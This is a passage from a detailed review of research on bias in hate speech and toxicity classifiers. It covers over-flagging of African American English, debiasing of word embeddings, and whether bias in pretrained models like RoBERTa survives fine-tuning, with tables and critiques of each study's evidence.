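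Estimated dialect is a poor stand-in for race. A Black author who writes in standard English probably faces much less bias than the dialect figures suggest, and a white author who writes in AAE probably faces more. The survey data use self-reported race instead and still show a 1.5-fold gap. Resende and colleagues tested transcripts of spoken interviews as well as online text, and found weaker but still noticeable bias against AAE expressions in the transcripts.

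### Who decides what is offensive?

Some disagreements about labels come from the question labellers are asked, not from carelessness. In the experiment on context, workers who saw only the tweet were much more likely to call an AAE tweet offensive to someone than offensive to themselves. A project that asks whether a tweet is offensive to anyone will therefore collect many more toxic labels than one that asks whether it offends the worker, even with the same workers and tweets.

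The "-a" form of the n-word is the hardest case. In 2018, Waseem and colleagues criticised Davidson's dataset for labelling it offensive at all, because speakers of African American English use it so widely. Davidson and colleagues agreed that a classifier should not penalise Black people for using the word, but replied that this does not settle how to handle a white user directing it at a Black user. A classifier given only the text cannot distinguish the two cases, whatever its training data.

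Sap and colleagues recommend that dataset makers report who their labellers are and what they believe, and suggest that labellers should include people who speak AAE. The labels would then be better informed, but someone would still have to decide whose labels to use when labellers disagree, and Black Americans also disagree among themselves about AAE. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) adds that studies of AAE use "racial bias" to mean different things. For example, one study may measure false positives against existing labels, and another the overall rate of flagging. If those labels are biased, a classifier can match them perfectly and still be unfair.

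### Attempts at repair

One approach keeps the labels and tries to stop the classifier from using dialect. In *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020) used adversarial training, in which a second network learns to predict a tweet's dialect from the classifier's internal representation. The classifier learns to predict toxicity while making dialect as hard as possible to predict from that representation. Xia and colleagues reported a substantial fall in false positives for AAE, with little loss of accuracy.

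Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, thought those gains were small and compared three other remedies. Debiased training discourages a model from relying on a known shortcut, such as dialect. Data filtering removes some training examples, including those a model gets right too easily, because it may be using a shortcut on them. The third remedy changes the labels. They had GPT-3, a large language model from OpenAI, rewrite AAE tweets in white-aligned English. If a classifier labeled the rewritten version non-toxic, they gave the original tweet the same label.

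Relabelling weakened the link between AAE and toxicity more than the other two methods did. This fits the view that the labels are a major source of the bias, since methods that leave the labels unchanged have to counteract the bias in them. But Zhou and colleagues warned against using relabelling on a real platform. GPT-3 might remove an insult while changing the dialect, or get the tweet's meaning wrong. Relabelling also uses white-aligned English as the standard for judging AAE, which is close to the original problem.

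When a general classifier flags a tweet that Blodgett's program identifies as AAE, Halevy and colleagues' system passes it to a second classifier with extra training on AAE. On the Founta data, this cut the false positive rate for AAE from 22.9 to 18.3 percent without reducing accuracy. But the test set had only 17 acceptable AAE tweets, so the improvement amounts to less than one tweet on average. The system still flagged AAE tweets 3.2 times as often as tweets in standard English.

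The second classifier also made a new kind of mistake. Halevy and colleagues examined errors that included three toxic tweets Blodgett's program had wrongly identified as AAE. Two of them attacked Black people, and the second classifier let those two through even though the general classifier had caught them. The safety of a more lenient rule for AAE therefore depends on how accurately the program identifies AAE.

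Jigsaw told Fortune in 2019 that it was working with Sap's team to improve Perspective. It did not say whether it would tell its labellers about an author's dialect or race.

### Tests of newer classifiers

Ghimire's 2025 benchmark tested toxic-bert, a freely available version of BERT fine-tuned on Jigsaw's labelled Wikipedia comments. It used 10,000 AAE tweets and 10,000 standard English tweets from Blodgett's collection, all of which the dialect program had scored above 0.8.

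| Average score | AAE | Standard English | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.279 | 0.148 | 1.9 |
| Obscene | 0.186 | 0.077 | 2.4 |
| Insult | 0.117 | 0.043 | 2.7 |
| Identity hate | 0.046 | 0.005 | 8.7 |

Ghimire rounds these to 1.8 times as high for toxicity and 8.8 times as high for identity hate. The second ratio compares two very low averages, and the higher one is 0.046, a score that would not get a post removed. Most AAE tweets also scored low for toxicity, with a median of about 0.05, but a minority with high scores raised the average. A platform might delete those tweets. Ghimire found that toxic-bert flagged more AAE tweets than standard English ones at every threshold between the extremes.

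The benchmark counts these flags as false positives on the assumption that all 20,000 tweets were harmless, but nobody read them to check, and some were surely harmful. Ghimire tested one older model rather than its recommended successor, Detoxify, though Resende and colleagues had already found dialect bias in two versions of Detoxify. Dees avoided the problem of unchecked tweets by labelling a set of AAE tweets by hand, and found that several classifiers, including a small fine-tuned transformer, performed poorly on them. None of these three studies tested large language models used as moderators, in which other researchers have also found dialect bias.

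Ghimire attributes the gap to a shortage of AAE in the training text, which would lead the model to treat unfamiliar language as toxic, but does not test this explanation. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, doubt that a shortage of data is the whole explanation, since AAE is a variety of English, the language with the most training data. They argue that classifiers judge a message by its words rather than by what it does. Their main evidence on reclaimed slurs comes from HateCheck, a set of test sentences published in 2021. Four classifiers correctly classified between about 18 and 40 percent of the harmless sentences with reclaimed slurs, but made almost no mistakes on harmless swearing. Sabadin and colleagues suggest that training data contain many friendly uses of swearing but few of slurs.

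Their own experiments cover eleven languages and include no new measurements of AAE, and two of the three authors work for a company, Tuteliq.

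## Experiments that change the embeddings and retest the classifier

Labelled examples alone can make a classifier unfair, as they did in Davidson and colleagues' models, but biased embeddings could make it worse. The direct test is to change only the embeddings, retrain the same classifier on the same labelled posts, and see whether its errors change. If the bias transfer hypothesis is right, the less biased the embeddings, the fairer the classifier should be.

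### Removing a gender direction

The best-known way to reduce bias in embeddings comes from *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016), which used word2vec embeddings trained on Google News. The researchers first looked for a direction that represents gender. Subtracting the numbers for "he" from those for "she" gives an arrow from "he" to "she". "Woman" minus "man" gives a slightly different arrow, partly because "man" has other uses, as in "man the station". The researchers took ten such pairs and calculated the single direction that best accounts for all ten differences.

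Their main method, hard debiasing, then removes this direction from every word that is not gendered by definition. If g is the gender direction, with length 1, the new embedding of a word w is

new w = (w − (w · g) g) / |w − (w · g) g|

The numerator subtracts the part of w along g, and dividing by the denominator restores the length to 1. Another step adjusts pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that they differ only in gender, which leaves both equally close to "babysit".

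Here is an invented example with three numbers per word, where the first number is the gender direction:

| Word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| she | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | (0.8, 0.6, 0) |
| he | (−0.8, 0.6, 0) | (−0.8, 0.6, 0) |
| nurse | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| receptionist | (0.6, 0.64, 0.48) | (0, 0.8, 0.6) |

Before debiasing, "nurse" has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with "she" and 0 with "he". Afterwards it has 0.6 with both.

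Soft debiasing is a milder version. It applies one transformation to all the embeddings, chosen to shrink the gender component of neutral words while changing the similarities between words as little as possible. A setting called λ controls the balance between the two aims.

To test the methods, Bolukbasi's team automatically generated 150 analogies of the form "she is to X as he is to Y" and had ten American online workers judge each one. A majority of the workers called 19 percent of the analogies stereotyped before hard debiasing and 6 percent afterwards. The original embeddings completed "he is to doctor as she is to" with "nurse", and the debiased ones with "physician". Scores on standard tests of word meaning barely changed. Soft debiasing removed less of the bias. None of these tests involved a content classifier.

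### What debiasing leaves behind

In the invented example, debiasing lowers the similarity between "nurse" and "receptionist" only from 0.87 to 0.80. It cuts the link between each job and "she" but leaves the two jobs close together. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, found the same pattern in real embeddings.

They took the 500 most female and 500 most male words by the original measure, leaving out words like "mother", and had a program sort them into two clusters without gender labels. The clusters matched the words' original gender 99.9 percent of the time before hard debiasing and 92.5 percent afterwards, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. They also trained a classifier to predict the original gender of words from their embeddings. After training on 1,000 debiased words, it classified about 89 percent of 4,000 others correctly, compared with 98 percent before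 debiasing. With a different debiasing method, which trains GloVe to store gender in one removable number, the classifier was right 97 percent of the time.

Some of this clustering comes from subject matter. "Bra" and "breastfeeding" were among the most female words, and "knee surgery" and "training camp" among the most male, so a program could separate many of them by topic. Bolukbasi and colleagues had already pointed out that words with the same gender bias can be close for good reasons, as "mathematician" and "geometry" are. But a classifier can use a cluster regardless of what caused it. Gonen and Goldberg give the example of a program that screens résumés without being told anyone's gender and learns to favour words from the male cluster.

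Their result also complicates tests of bias transfer. If a researcher removes the gender direction and the classifier's errors stay the same, the bias may not transfer, or most of it may have remained in the embeddings.

### Turning the bias up and down

For this reason, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) chose two other methods in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* and checked that both changed the word clusters. They knew of no earlier study that tested whether reducing embedding bias makes applications fairer, although they counted 34 papers from 2020 onwards that used WEAT or its version for sentences.

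One method edits the training text. Deleting some of the sentences that pair "she" with "housekeeper" weakens the stereotype, and deleting some that pair "he" with "housekeeper" strengthens it. The researchers never removed more than 5 percent of the text. The other method, Attract-Repel, edits finished embeddings by pulling chosen pairs of words together and pushing others apart. It can also make embeddings either more or less biased.

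After each change, they measured bias with WEAT and trained a convolutional network to detect hate speech. They froze the embeddings, so training could not alter them and any embedding bias had a good chance of reaching the classifier. They trained the English classifier on the Founta tweets and labelled 10,000 test tweets by hand as aimed at men, at women or at neither. The Spanish data covered hate against women and against migrants.

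They compared groups by recall, the share of abusive posts that a classifier catches, and by precision, the share of its flags that are correct. Recall is 1 minus the false negative rate, so a gap in recall is target bias. A gap in precision doesn't prove that false positive rates are unequal, because precision also depends on how much abuse each group receives. If a classifier catches 80 percent of abusive posts and wrongly flags 10 percent of acceptable ones for each of two groups, its precision is 47 percent for a group where 10 percent of the posts are abusive and 89 percent for a group where 50 percent are.

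In English, WEAT showed no overall relationship with either gap. When the researchers separated the two methods, higher WEAT scores went with a larger recall gap for edited embeddings but a smaller one for edited text, and the two trends cancelled out. In Spanish, there were no positive correlations for gender and only one for migrants, which was in recall for embeddings trained on edited text with fastText, a relative of word2vec that also uses parts of words. The researchers thought this correlation was probably noise.

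The choice of embeddings may still have mattered. With unmodified fastText embeddings, the English classifier's precision was 10 points higher for hate aimed at men than for hate aimed at women, but with word2vec embeddings of the same tweets, it was 4 points lower. Retraining a classifier can shift such gaps by chance, but a reversal of 14 points suggests that embeddings can affect fairness in ways that WEAT doesn't measure.

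Earlier Spanish tests partly measured grammar, because words that share a grammatical gender tend to have similar embeddings. Researchers had translated the English word lists literally, and many of the resulting science and arts words, such as "ciencia" and "geometría", are feminine. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues wrote balanced lists instead. For migrants they used first names such as "Brayan" and "Yamileth", taken from a study of which names people consider upper or lower class, so that list may measure attitudes to class as much as to migration.

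### Matching the word lists to the task

A more basic objection is that the English WEAT lists, which link gender with careers, maths and science, had little to do with hate speech, and a classifier could be unfair to women for reasons unrelated to those topics. Katô and Miyao argued that the missing correlation might only show that the two measures captured different biases, and repeated the experiment with word lists drawn from the test data.

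To find hateful words, they calculated how much more common each word is in hateful tweets than in tweets generally:

PMI = log₂ (share of words in hateful tweets that are w / share of words in all tweets that are w)

A word that makes up 0.4 percent of the words in hateful tweets and 0.1 percent overall has a PMI of log₂ 4, or 2. The researchers took the 40 words with the highest PMI, ignoring rare ones, and chose the final list by hand. They used a similar method to find words typical of tweets about men, tweets about women, and tweets in white-sounding or African American-sounding English.

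The table shows how closely WEAT scores tracked each gap across the 45 sets of embeddings. The pronoun figures are for the harder version of the doctor-or-secretary task, in which grammar gives no clue.

| Task and embeddings | Correlation with precision gap | Correlation with recall gap |
|---|---|---|
| Pronouns, word2vec | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Pronouns, fastText | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Hate speech, gender, word2vec | −0.11 | 0.33 |
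| Hate speech, gender, fastText | −0.14 | 0.21 |
| Hate speech, race, word2vec | 0.24 | −0.20 |
| Hate speech, race, fastText | 0.09 | −0.13 |

The objection was correct for the pronoun task. With the original WEAT word lists, the correlations for that task lay between −0.22 and 0.11, so the choice of words had hidden a strong relationship. Some of that strength is expected, because the researchers had edited the embeddings of the same job titles that the pronoun test uses.

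For hate speech, better-matched word lists helped much less. Only the correlation of 0.33 was statistically significant, and it accounts for about 11 percent of the variation in the rankings. Poorly matched lists are therefore not the main reason WEAT fails to predict a hate speech classifier's errors.

The correlations are small, but all eight for hate speech in the table have the sign expected if bias in the embeddings carries over to the classifier. If words for men lie closer to hateful words, the classifier should flag more tweets aimed at men. It would then catch more of the abuse against them, which raises the recall gap, and wrongly flag more tweets, which lowers the precision gap. For race the signs should be reversed, because the race test measures how close African American-sounding words lie to hateful ones. The eight results are not independent, because precision and recall often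 move in opposite directions, but the pattern fits a weak transfer of bias better than none at all. Katô and Miyao put more weight on how small the correlations are, and conclude that measures of embedding bias can't predict biased behaviour in hate speech detection.

### Closeness to swear words

Elsafoury, Wilson and colleagues (2022), in *SOS*, designed the measure of closeness to swear words that produced the earlier scores for 4chan and Google News embeddings. "SOS" stands for systematic offensive stereotyping, their term for a link between marginalised groups and profanity. They averaged the embeddings of 279 swear words and calculated the cosine similarity c between this average and each of a list of identity terms. They then rescaled the results within each set of embeddings:

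score = (c − lowest c) / (highest c − lowest c)

The term closest to the swear words always scores 1 and the furthest always scores 0. Similarities of 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30 give the same scores as similarities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. A high score for women therefore means that words for women lie closer to profanity than the other identity terms in that set do. It doesn't mean that the set links people with profanity more strongly than another set does.

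In 14 of the 15 sets, marginalised groups had a higher average score than their comparison groups. Removing gender bias changed how the groups ranked. In GloVe embeddings of Wikipedia and news text, one debiasing method lowered the score for women from 0.44 to 0.27 but raised the score for non-white groups from 0.23 to 0.35. The researchers warn that debiasing for one group may increase bias against another. Some of the rise could come from the rescaling, since moving one group's words can change the other groups' scores.

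To check the scores, the team compared them with surveys of young people's experience of online hate. They report a positive correlation, but for each set of embeddings it was calculated from only three groups (women, LGBTQ people and non-white people), and the correlation was negative for the sets with the highest scores for women.

They then trained two kinds of neural network on four hate speech datasets with each set of embeddings, and compared the SOS scores with the networks' F1, a measure of accuracy that combines precision and recall. All eight correlations were positive, between 0.10 and 0.40, but none was statistically significant. With only 15 sets of embeddings, a correlation has to exceed about 0.51 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. They also tried four older measures of bias. Of the 40 correlations across all five measures, one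 was significant, and chance alone would produce about two.

An earlier version of the experiment shows how unstable these correlations are. Elsafoury (2022), in *Darkness can not drive out darkness*, used only five sets of embeddings and found a correlation of 0.97 for one network on one dataset. The later version used 15 sets and a different list of swear words, and found a correlation of 0.10 for the same kind of network on the same dataset.

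F1 is also a poor guide to fairness because, like overall accuracy, it can hide differences between groups. Closeness to profanity might even help a classifier recognise abuse. Elsafoury's thesis summary reports that embeddings trained on Twitter, Urban Dictionary and 4chan posts detected hate speech better than those trained on Wikipedia and news. With the better of the two networks, the social media embeddings scored an F1 of 0.84 to 0.85 on Davidson's tweets, against 0.77 to 0.82 for the others, but they did slightly worse on a set of racist tweets. The thesis summary describes the link between offensive stereotyping and detection performance as inconclusive and attributes this to the limitations of the bias measures.

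### Who wrote the post and whom it attacks

Sun, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Static Embeddings for Hate Speech Detection*, came closer to measuring the harm itself because they used real posts with information about their authors or targets. One dataset has 83,077 tweets and includes each author's gender and race. The other has 44,671 posts and identifies which groups the offensive ones target. They trained the same kind of network on each dataset with frozen word2vec, fastText and GloVe embeddings, both in their original form and after hard and soft debiasing.

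The table shows the results for the original embeddings, with the paper's regression figures converted to odds. A minus sign means the classifier made fewer errors for the group named first.

| Difference in the odds of an error | word2vec | fastText | GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable post flagged: women authors vs men | −2% | −7% | +5% |
| Acceptable post flagged: non-white authors vs white | −13% | −3% | −9% |
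| Abuse missed: aimed at women vs men | −34% | +29% | +72% |
| Abuse missed: aimed at Black people vs white | −57% | −56% | −35% |
| Abuse missed: aimed at Asian people vs white | −9% | +53% | −55% |

The first two rows measure author bias. In five of the six comparisons, the classifiers wrongly flagged posts by women or non-white authors slightly less often than posts by men or white authors. The exception was the gender comparison with GloVe embeddings, where the difference was not statistically significant. The classifiers were also better at catching hateful posts by non-white authors.

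This result doesn't necessarily contradict the evidence on African American English (AAE), because the dataset records race rather than dialect, and "non-white" includes many people who don't speak AAE. It does show that a classifier can use embeddings that haven't been debiased without over-flagging minority authors as a group.

Target bias was larger but inconsistent. The fastText and GloVe classifiers missed more abuse aimed at women than at men, while the word2vec classifier missed more abuse aimed at men. The comparisons with white targets are imprecise because the dataset has only 660 entries for abuse aimed at white people.

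Debiasing did little to help. The paper's results table shows that hard debiasing increased false positives for women authors relative to men with word2vec and fastText and barely changed them with GloVe, although the paper's text reports a reduction. Soft debiasing of fastText produced the largest increase for women, which was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07).

For targets, the only significant changes made matters worse. The original word2vec classifier's odds of missing abuse were 34 percent lower when the abuse was aimed at women than when it was aimed at men. After either kind of debiasing, they were about 30 percent higher. The two p-values were 0.041 and 0.042, and the team tested 18 such changes, so this could be due to chance. But Sun and colleagues note that Park and colleagues also found, in 2018, that debiased word2vec embeddings increased gender bias when the training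 data was not also balanced.

The abstract is more positive than these results. It presents the study as showing how embedding bias "propagates into downstream tasks" and how well embedding measures predict it. The support for this comes from a separate analysis that compared the classifiers' errors with three measures of embedding bias: the average distance between group names and supposedly neutral words, the strength of stereotyped analogies, and, for gender only, the difference in closeness to positive and negative words. None of the three predicted author bias. For target bias, classifiers whose embeddings scored as fairer on the first two measures missed less abuse aimed at Black and Asian people, relative to abuse aimed at white people. Classifiers whose embeddings scored as fairer on the third measure missed less abuse aimed at women, relative to abuse aimed at men.

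That is the best evidence of bias transfer in these experiments, but one or two unusual sets of embeddings could produce the pattern, because there were only nine sets for each kind of bias (three originals and six debiased versions). The pattern also fails in the clearest individual case, where debiasing word2vec slightly improved its sentiment score for gender but the classifier became worse at catching abuse aimed at women.

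The source of one of the three sets is also uncertain. The paper says its GloVe embeddings were trained on two billion tweets, but its footnote links to a version trained on Wikipedia and news text. The team used embeddings with 300 numbers per word, which matches the linked file. The Twitter version that Elsafoury and colleagues tested has 200. If the link is right, none of the three sets was trained on social media text, so the results can't show how embeddings trained on tweets behave.

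Changing the embeddings can still change how the classifier scores a particular post. Sun and colleagues list the offensive posts whose scores rose most after soft debiasing. One is a joke that wishes readers a happy Chinese New Year and a "traffic free drive to work", which plays on a stereotype about Asian drivers. Its score rose from 0.10 to 0.62. The list contains only the largest improvements, and retraining alone changes some scores, so the list illustrates how debiasing might help but not how often it does.

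### Do biased embeddings silence minority speakers?

Papers on embedding bias often warn of censorship. Elsafoury and colleagues, for example, write that linking marginalised groups with profanity might lead platforms to block and silence them. For that to happen, a classifier must wrongly flag more posts *by* members of those groups, at least partly because of its embeddings.

The evidence that biased embeddings make classifiers over-flag some groups' posts is weak. Among these experiments, only Sun and colleagues examined errors by the author's recorded race and gender, and they found little over-flagging. Katô and Miyao compared tweets by estimated dialect and found correlations too small to distinguish from chance. The other experiments measured overall accuracy or how classifiers handled abuse aimed at a group. If embedding bias does harm people through these classifiers, the results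 suggest it is slightly more likely to leave them unprotected from abuse than to get their posts removed.

These studies don't rule out a small effect, because most of them compared a few dozen sets of embeddings or fewer and their bias measures disagree with one another. But their results mean that a better WEAT score is not evidence of a fairer classifier. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues advise developers to test the finished application instead.

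The embeddings clearly did cause the bias in Speer's sentiment program, which had no labels for names or nationalities. Embedding bias may therefore matter most for groups that a classifier's labelled posts rarely mention. An experiment could test this by removing a group's posts from the training data a few at a time and measuring how much more the choice of embeddings then affects the errors. None of these studies ran this experiment.

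## Experiments on whether pretraining bias survives fine-tuning

Bias from general text has more chance to fade in transformers than in frozen embeddings, because fine-tuning adjusts the whole model. *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (Steed, Panda and colleagues, 2022) tested how much of that bias survives. In one experiment, they removed comments about a group from the labelled data and checked whether the bias remained, which is close to the experiment missing for static embeddings.

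They used RoBERTa, a version of BERT retrained on about 165 gigabytes of English books, news and web pages. They fine-tuned it on the Wikipedia comments from Google's toxicity research and tracked 50 identity terms. For comparison, they also trained it to predict people's occupations from online biographies.

### Measuring bias before and after

To measure bias before fine-tuning, Steed and colleagues gave RoBERTa unfinished sentences about, for example, a gay person or a Muslim friend. They took the 20 words it ranked as most likely to come next, such as "awesome" or "dangerous", and used a separate sentiment classifier to score how negative those words were. The average for each identity term is its negative sentiment score. RoBERTa sometimes suggested words that referred back to the group itself, so the researchers dropped predicted words that were on the list of identity terms. The sentiment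 classifier was also a fine-tuned RoBERTa, so it could have added its own bias.

After fine-tuning, they calculated a ratio for each term:

false positive ratio = share of harmless comments with the term that the classifier flags / share of all harmless comments that it flags

If a classifier flags 3 percent of all harmless comments but 12 percent of those containing "gay", the ratio for "gay" is 4. A ratio of 1 means the term makes no difference. (The formula printed in the paper appears to be reversed, since it describes toxic comments that the classifier misses. The definition here follows the paper's text and Steed and colleagues' slides.)

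### Changing the model before fine-tuning

If bias transfers, changing the pretrained model should change the classifier's errors. Steed and colleagues made some versions of RoBERTa by adding random noise to its embeddings, and another by skipping pretraining and starting from random weights. The correlations in the table compare each version with the original RoBERTa across the 50 terms.

| Starting model | Accuracy after fine-tuning | Correlation of negative sentiment scores | Correlation of false positive ratios |
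|---|---|---|---|
| Original RoBERTa | 94.3% | 1 | 1 |
| Uniform noise added | 93.1% | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| Gaussian noise added | 80.4% | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| No pretraining | 67.4% | −0.21 | 0.64 |

The model without pretraining had no associations from general text, but after fine-tuning it tended to over-flag the same terms as the original model. The labelled comments alone must therefore be able to produce much of this pattern. Noise or a lack of pretraining slightly lowered the typical bias, but the largest biases, such as the one against "gay", did not shrink and sometimes grew.

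The accuracy figures make the other differences hard to interpret. If Steed and colleagues measured accuracy on ordinary Wikipedia comments, a program that called every comment acceptable would have been right about 90 percent of the time, far more often than the model without pretraining. Some of the fall in correlation to 0.64 could come from that model's haphazard errors rather than from the loss of associations learned in pretraining.

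The researchers also tried SentDebias, which extends hard debiasing to transformers. A setting, γ, controls how much of the biased component it subtracts, and a γ of 1 removes all of it. The paper gives results for this method only on the biographies, not on toxicity. SentDebias reduced the model's association between occupations and pronouns but barely changed the classifier, which still recognised surgeons 1.3 times as often from biographies with "he" as from those with "she". Even at a γ of 50, which reverses the gender component and makes it 49 times as large, the classifier's errors had a correlation of 0.96 with those of the original. This suggests that fine-tuning can compensate for large changes to the embeddings.

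### Why bias before and after can be correlated without transfer

For the original RoBERTa, negative sentiment scores and false positive ratios had a correlation of 0.59. The fine-tuned classifier tended to over-flag the terms that the pretrained model linked with negative words. "Gay" and "homosexual" scored especially high on both measures.

That looks like bias transfer, but Steed and colleagues suggest that it could also happen because the same culture produced both the pretraining data and the labelled comments. People use "gay" as an insult on web pages and in Wikipedia arguments, so RoBERTa could learn the association in pretraining and the classifier could learn it again from the comments.

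Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 30 percent of harmless comments containing "gay", 12 percent of those containing "Muslim" and 3 percent of those containing "tall", and the pretrained model's sentiment scores rank the words in the same order. The scores correlate with the error rates, but if a classifier without pretraining makes the same errors, pretraining didn't contribute to them.

To separate the two explanations, Steed and colleagues used regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. Across all the pretrained versions, including those with noise or with comments removed, a 0.1 rise in a term's negative sentiment score, a large change of about one standard deviation, went with a 3.7 percent rise in false positives. A 10 percent rise in toxic mentions of the term in the labelled data went with a 6.3 percent rise. Terms differ in toxicity by much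 more than 10 percent. By the earlier estimates, about 58 percent of the Wikipedia comments containing "gay" were toxic, against 3 percent of those containing "bisexual".

The regression tables support a more cautious conclusion than the paper's claim that the labelled data explain most of the link between bias before and after fine-tuning. For the unmodified RoBERTa, the version most like one a platform would use, the two effects are nearly equal, at about 5.9 and 6.5 percent. If the labelled data explained the link, the effect of negative sentiment should shrink once the regression accounts for toxic mentions. It barely changes in the Wikipedia task, where the coefficient goes from 0.569 to 0.591, although the corresponding effect in the biography task shrinks and changes sign.

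With a second measure of pretraining bias, the coefficient for the Wikipedia task fell from 0.399 to 0.292 and was no longer statistically significant. So the evidence for the shared-culture explanation is good for occupations but mixed for toxicity. The number of toxic mentions is also a crude summary of what a classifier learns from labelled comments, because it leaves out the sentences around the word. Shared culture could affect the classifier through those sentences without showing up in the regression.

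Steed and colleagues compared each classifier's errors with the sentiment scores of its own starting model. For the classifier without pretraining, the starting model had random weights, and its scores did not predict the classifier's errors. A sharper test would check whether the original RoBERTa's sentiment scores also predict that classifier's errors. If they predicted the errors of the pretrained and non-pretrained classifiers equally well, shared culture would be enough to explain the correlation.

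### Removing comments that mention a group

The clearest sign of transfer comes from changing the labelled data. Steed and colleagues removed all comments that mentioned identity terms in some runs and only the toxic ones in others, then fine-tuned the models again.

Removing mentions of the terms from the fine-tuning data did little to change which ones the pretrained RoBERTa classifier over-flagged. The terms' false positive ratios still correlated with the original ratios at 0.99 after toxic mentions were removed, and at 0.93 after every mention was removed. Without pretraining, the correlation after removing every mention was only 0.09.

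This is probably because a model without pretraining starts with random numbers for "gay". If no labelled comment contains the word, fine-tuning doesn't teach the model to treat it as toxic. Pretrained RoBERTa's representation of "gay" already reflects how people use the word online, so its toxicity score can rise with those of insults, much as the association with "illegal" lowered the score of "Mexican" in Speer's sentiment program. Steed and colleagues present this as speculation, but they found that their classifier labelled the single word "gay" as toxic.

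This supports the idea that pretraining matters most for groups that the labelled data do not cover. However, even a small number of labelled comments containing "gay" was enough to give the model without pretraining the same bias as the pretrained one.

Deleting the comments that mention a group is therefore a poor remedy, because it removes the examples that could have corrected the bias along with those that caused it.

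### Balancing the labelled comments

Elsafoury, Katsigiannis and Ramzan (2023) report in *On Bias and Fairness in NLP* that adding examples works better than removing them. They fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, on comments from one of Jigsaw's public datasets. They then compared applying SentDebias to the pretrained model, this time for a toxicity classifier, with rewriting the training comments so that each group appeared in the same contexts. For example, a comment about Black people also appeared in versions about white and Asian people, with the same label.

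The table shows the difference in false positive rates between marginalised groups and the groups they were compared with, in percentage points.

| Groups and model | No remedy | Pretrained model debiased | Training comments balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, ALBERT | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Gender, BERT | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| Gender, RoBERTa | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Race, ALBERT | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Race, BERT | 1.6 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
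| Race, RoBERTa | 0.3 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| Religion, ALBERT | 1.0 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| Religion, BERT | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| Religion, RoBERTa | 2.2 | 2.1 | 0.1 |

(For gender with BERT, a second table in the paper has 9 points instead of 0.8, which looks like a misprint.)

Debiasing the pretrained model widened the gap in six of the nine cases. Balancing the comments narrowed it in eight and slightly improved overall performance. Balancing also made the classifiers more consistent. Swapping Black and white identities in a comment changed BERT's score by an average of 0.03 before balancing and 0.003 afterwards.

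Both results call for some caution. The initial gaps were small, so a few comments could account for some of the changes. Elsafoury and colleagues also built their test set by swapping identity words, the same technique they used to balance the training data, so the test favors models trained on the balanced data. They suggest that SentDebias may have failed because, like hard debiasing of static embeddings, it removes bias only superficially.

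Two other remedies did worse. Applying SentDebias after fine-tuning instead of before reduced most of the gaps almost to zero, but only because the classifiers had become little better than guessing. The other remedy added machine-altered toxic comments until about half of the comments about every group were toxic. This made the classifiers flag more comments, widened the false positive gap in five of nine cases, and lowered overall performance. Dixon and colleagues had instead corrected the imbalance in their data by adding acceptable text, which makes a classifier less likely to treat a group's name as a sign of toxicity.

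The paper also reports a positive correlation between bias before and after fine-tuning, but only when pretraining bias is measured with CrowS-Pairs, one of its three measures. CrowS-Pairs tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to a similar sentence about another group. SEAT, the version of WEAT for sentences, correlated negatively with unfairness, and the third measure was inconsistent. The CrowS-Pairs correlation also disappeared when Elsafoury and colleagues used the original test comments instead of the balanced ones. The study covered only three models and three kinds of bias, so this is weak evidence that pretraining bias survives fine-tuning.

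### Bias reduction that carried over

Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2021) found in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* that some of the reduction in a model's bias survives further fine-tuning. They first fine-tuned RoBERTa on one dataset while reducing its bias. They then discarded the layer that produced the score and fine-tuned the rest on a different dataset, without trying to reduce bias further.

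For bias against identity terms, their method in the first step was to delete a term from a post and see how much the model's score changed. With φ as the size of that change for a term, training minimised

classification error + α × (sum of φ² over the identity terms in the post)

where α sets how heavily to penalise reliance on the terms. For African American English (AAE), the table shows the results of adversarial training, the technique that Xia and colleagues had used.

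The researchers tested the classifiers for identity bias on 25,000 harmless sentences that each mentioned a group, taken from *New York Times* articles. For dialect bias, they used a large collection of AAE tweets and counted all of them as acceptable, though nobody had labelled them. The table shows the percentage that each classifier flagged.

| Final training data and test | One step, no bias reduction | Two steps, no bias reduction | Two steps, bias reduced in the first | One step, with bias reduction |
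|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts from Gab, news sentences | 27.9 | 33.3 | 24.7 | 18.8 |
| Posts from Stormfront, news sentences | 26.9 | 23.0 | 18.8 | 16.3 |
| Davidson's tweets, AAE tweets | 21.2 | 21.0 | 18.8 | 22.5 |

On data from Gab, a social network, and Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, reducing bias in the first step helped, but less than reducing it directly in the final classifier. On the tweets, it helped more than the direct method, which did not work at all. Accuracy on the original tasks fell only slightly.

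The benefit was unreliable. The Gab classifier's results varied by several percentage points between training runs, so its improvement on news sentences could be due to chance, although it also improved on template sentences. When Jin and colleagues tried to reduce identity bias and dialect bias together, using Stormfront posts and Founta's tweets in the first step, the Gab classifier flagged more of the news sentences than it did without any bias reduction.

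Jin and colleagues' result is evidence that fine-tuning leaves earlier learning partly intact, but not that associations from general text survive it. In the first step, the model learned directly that identity terms should not affect a hate speech score, and the second step was nearly the same task. A link between "gay" and negative words on the web is much less directly related to the final decision. The result is therefore compatible with the finding by Steed's team that changes to general associations had little effect.

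### Changing the pretraining text

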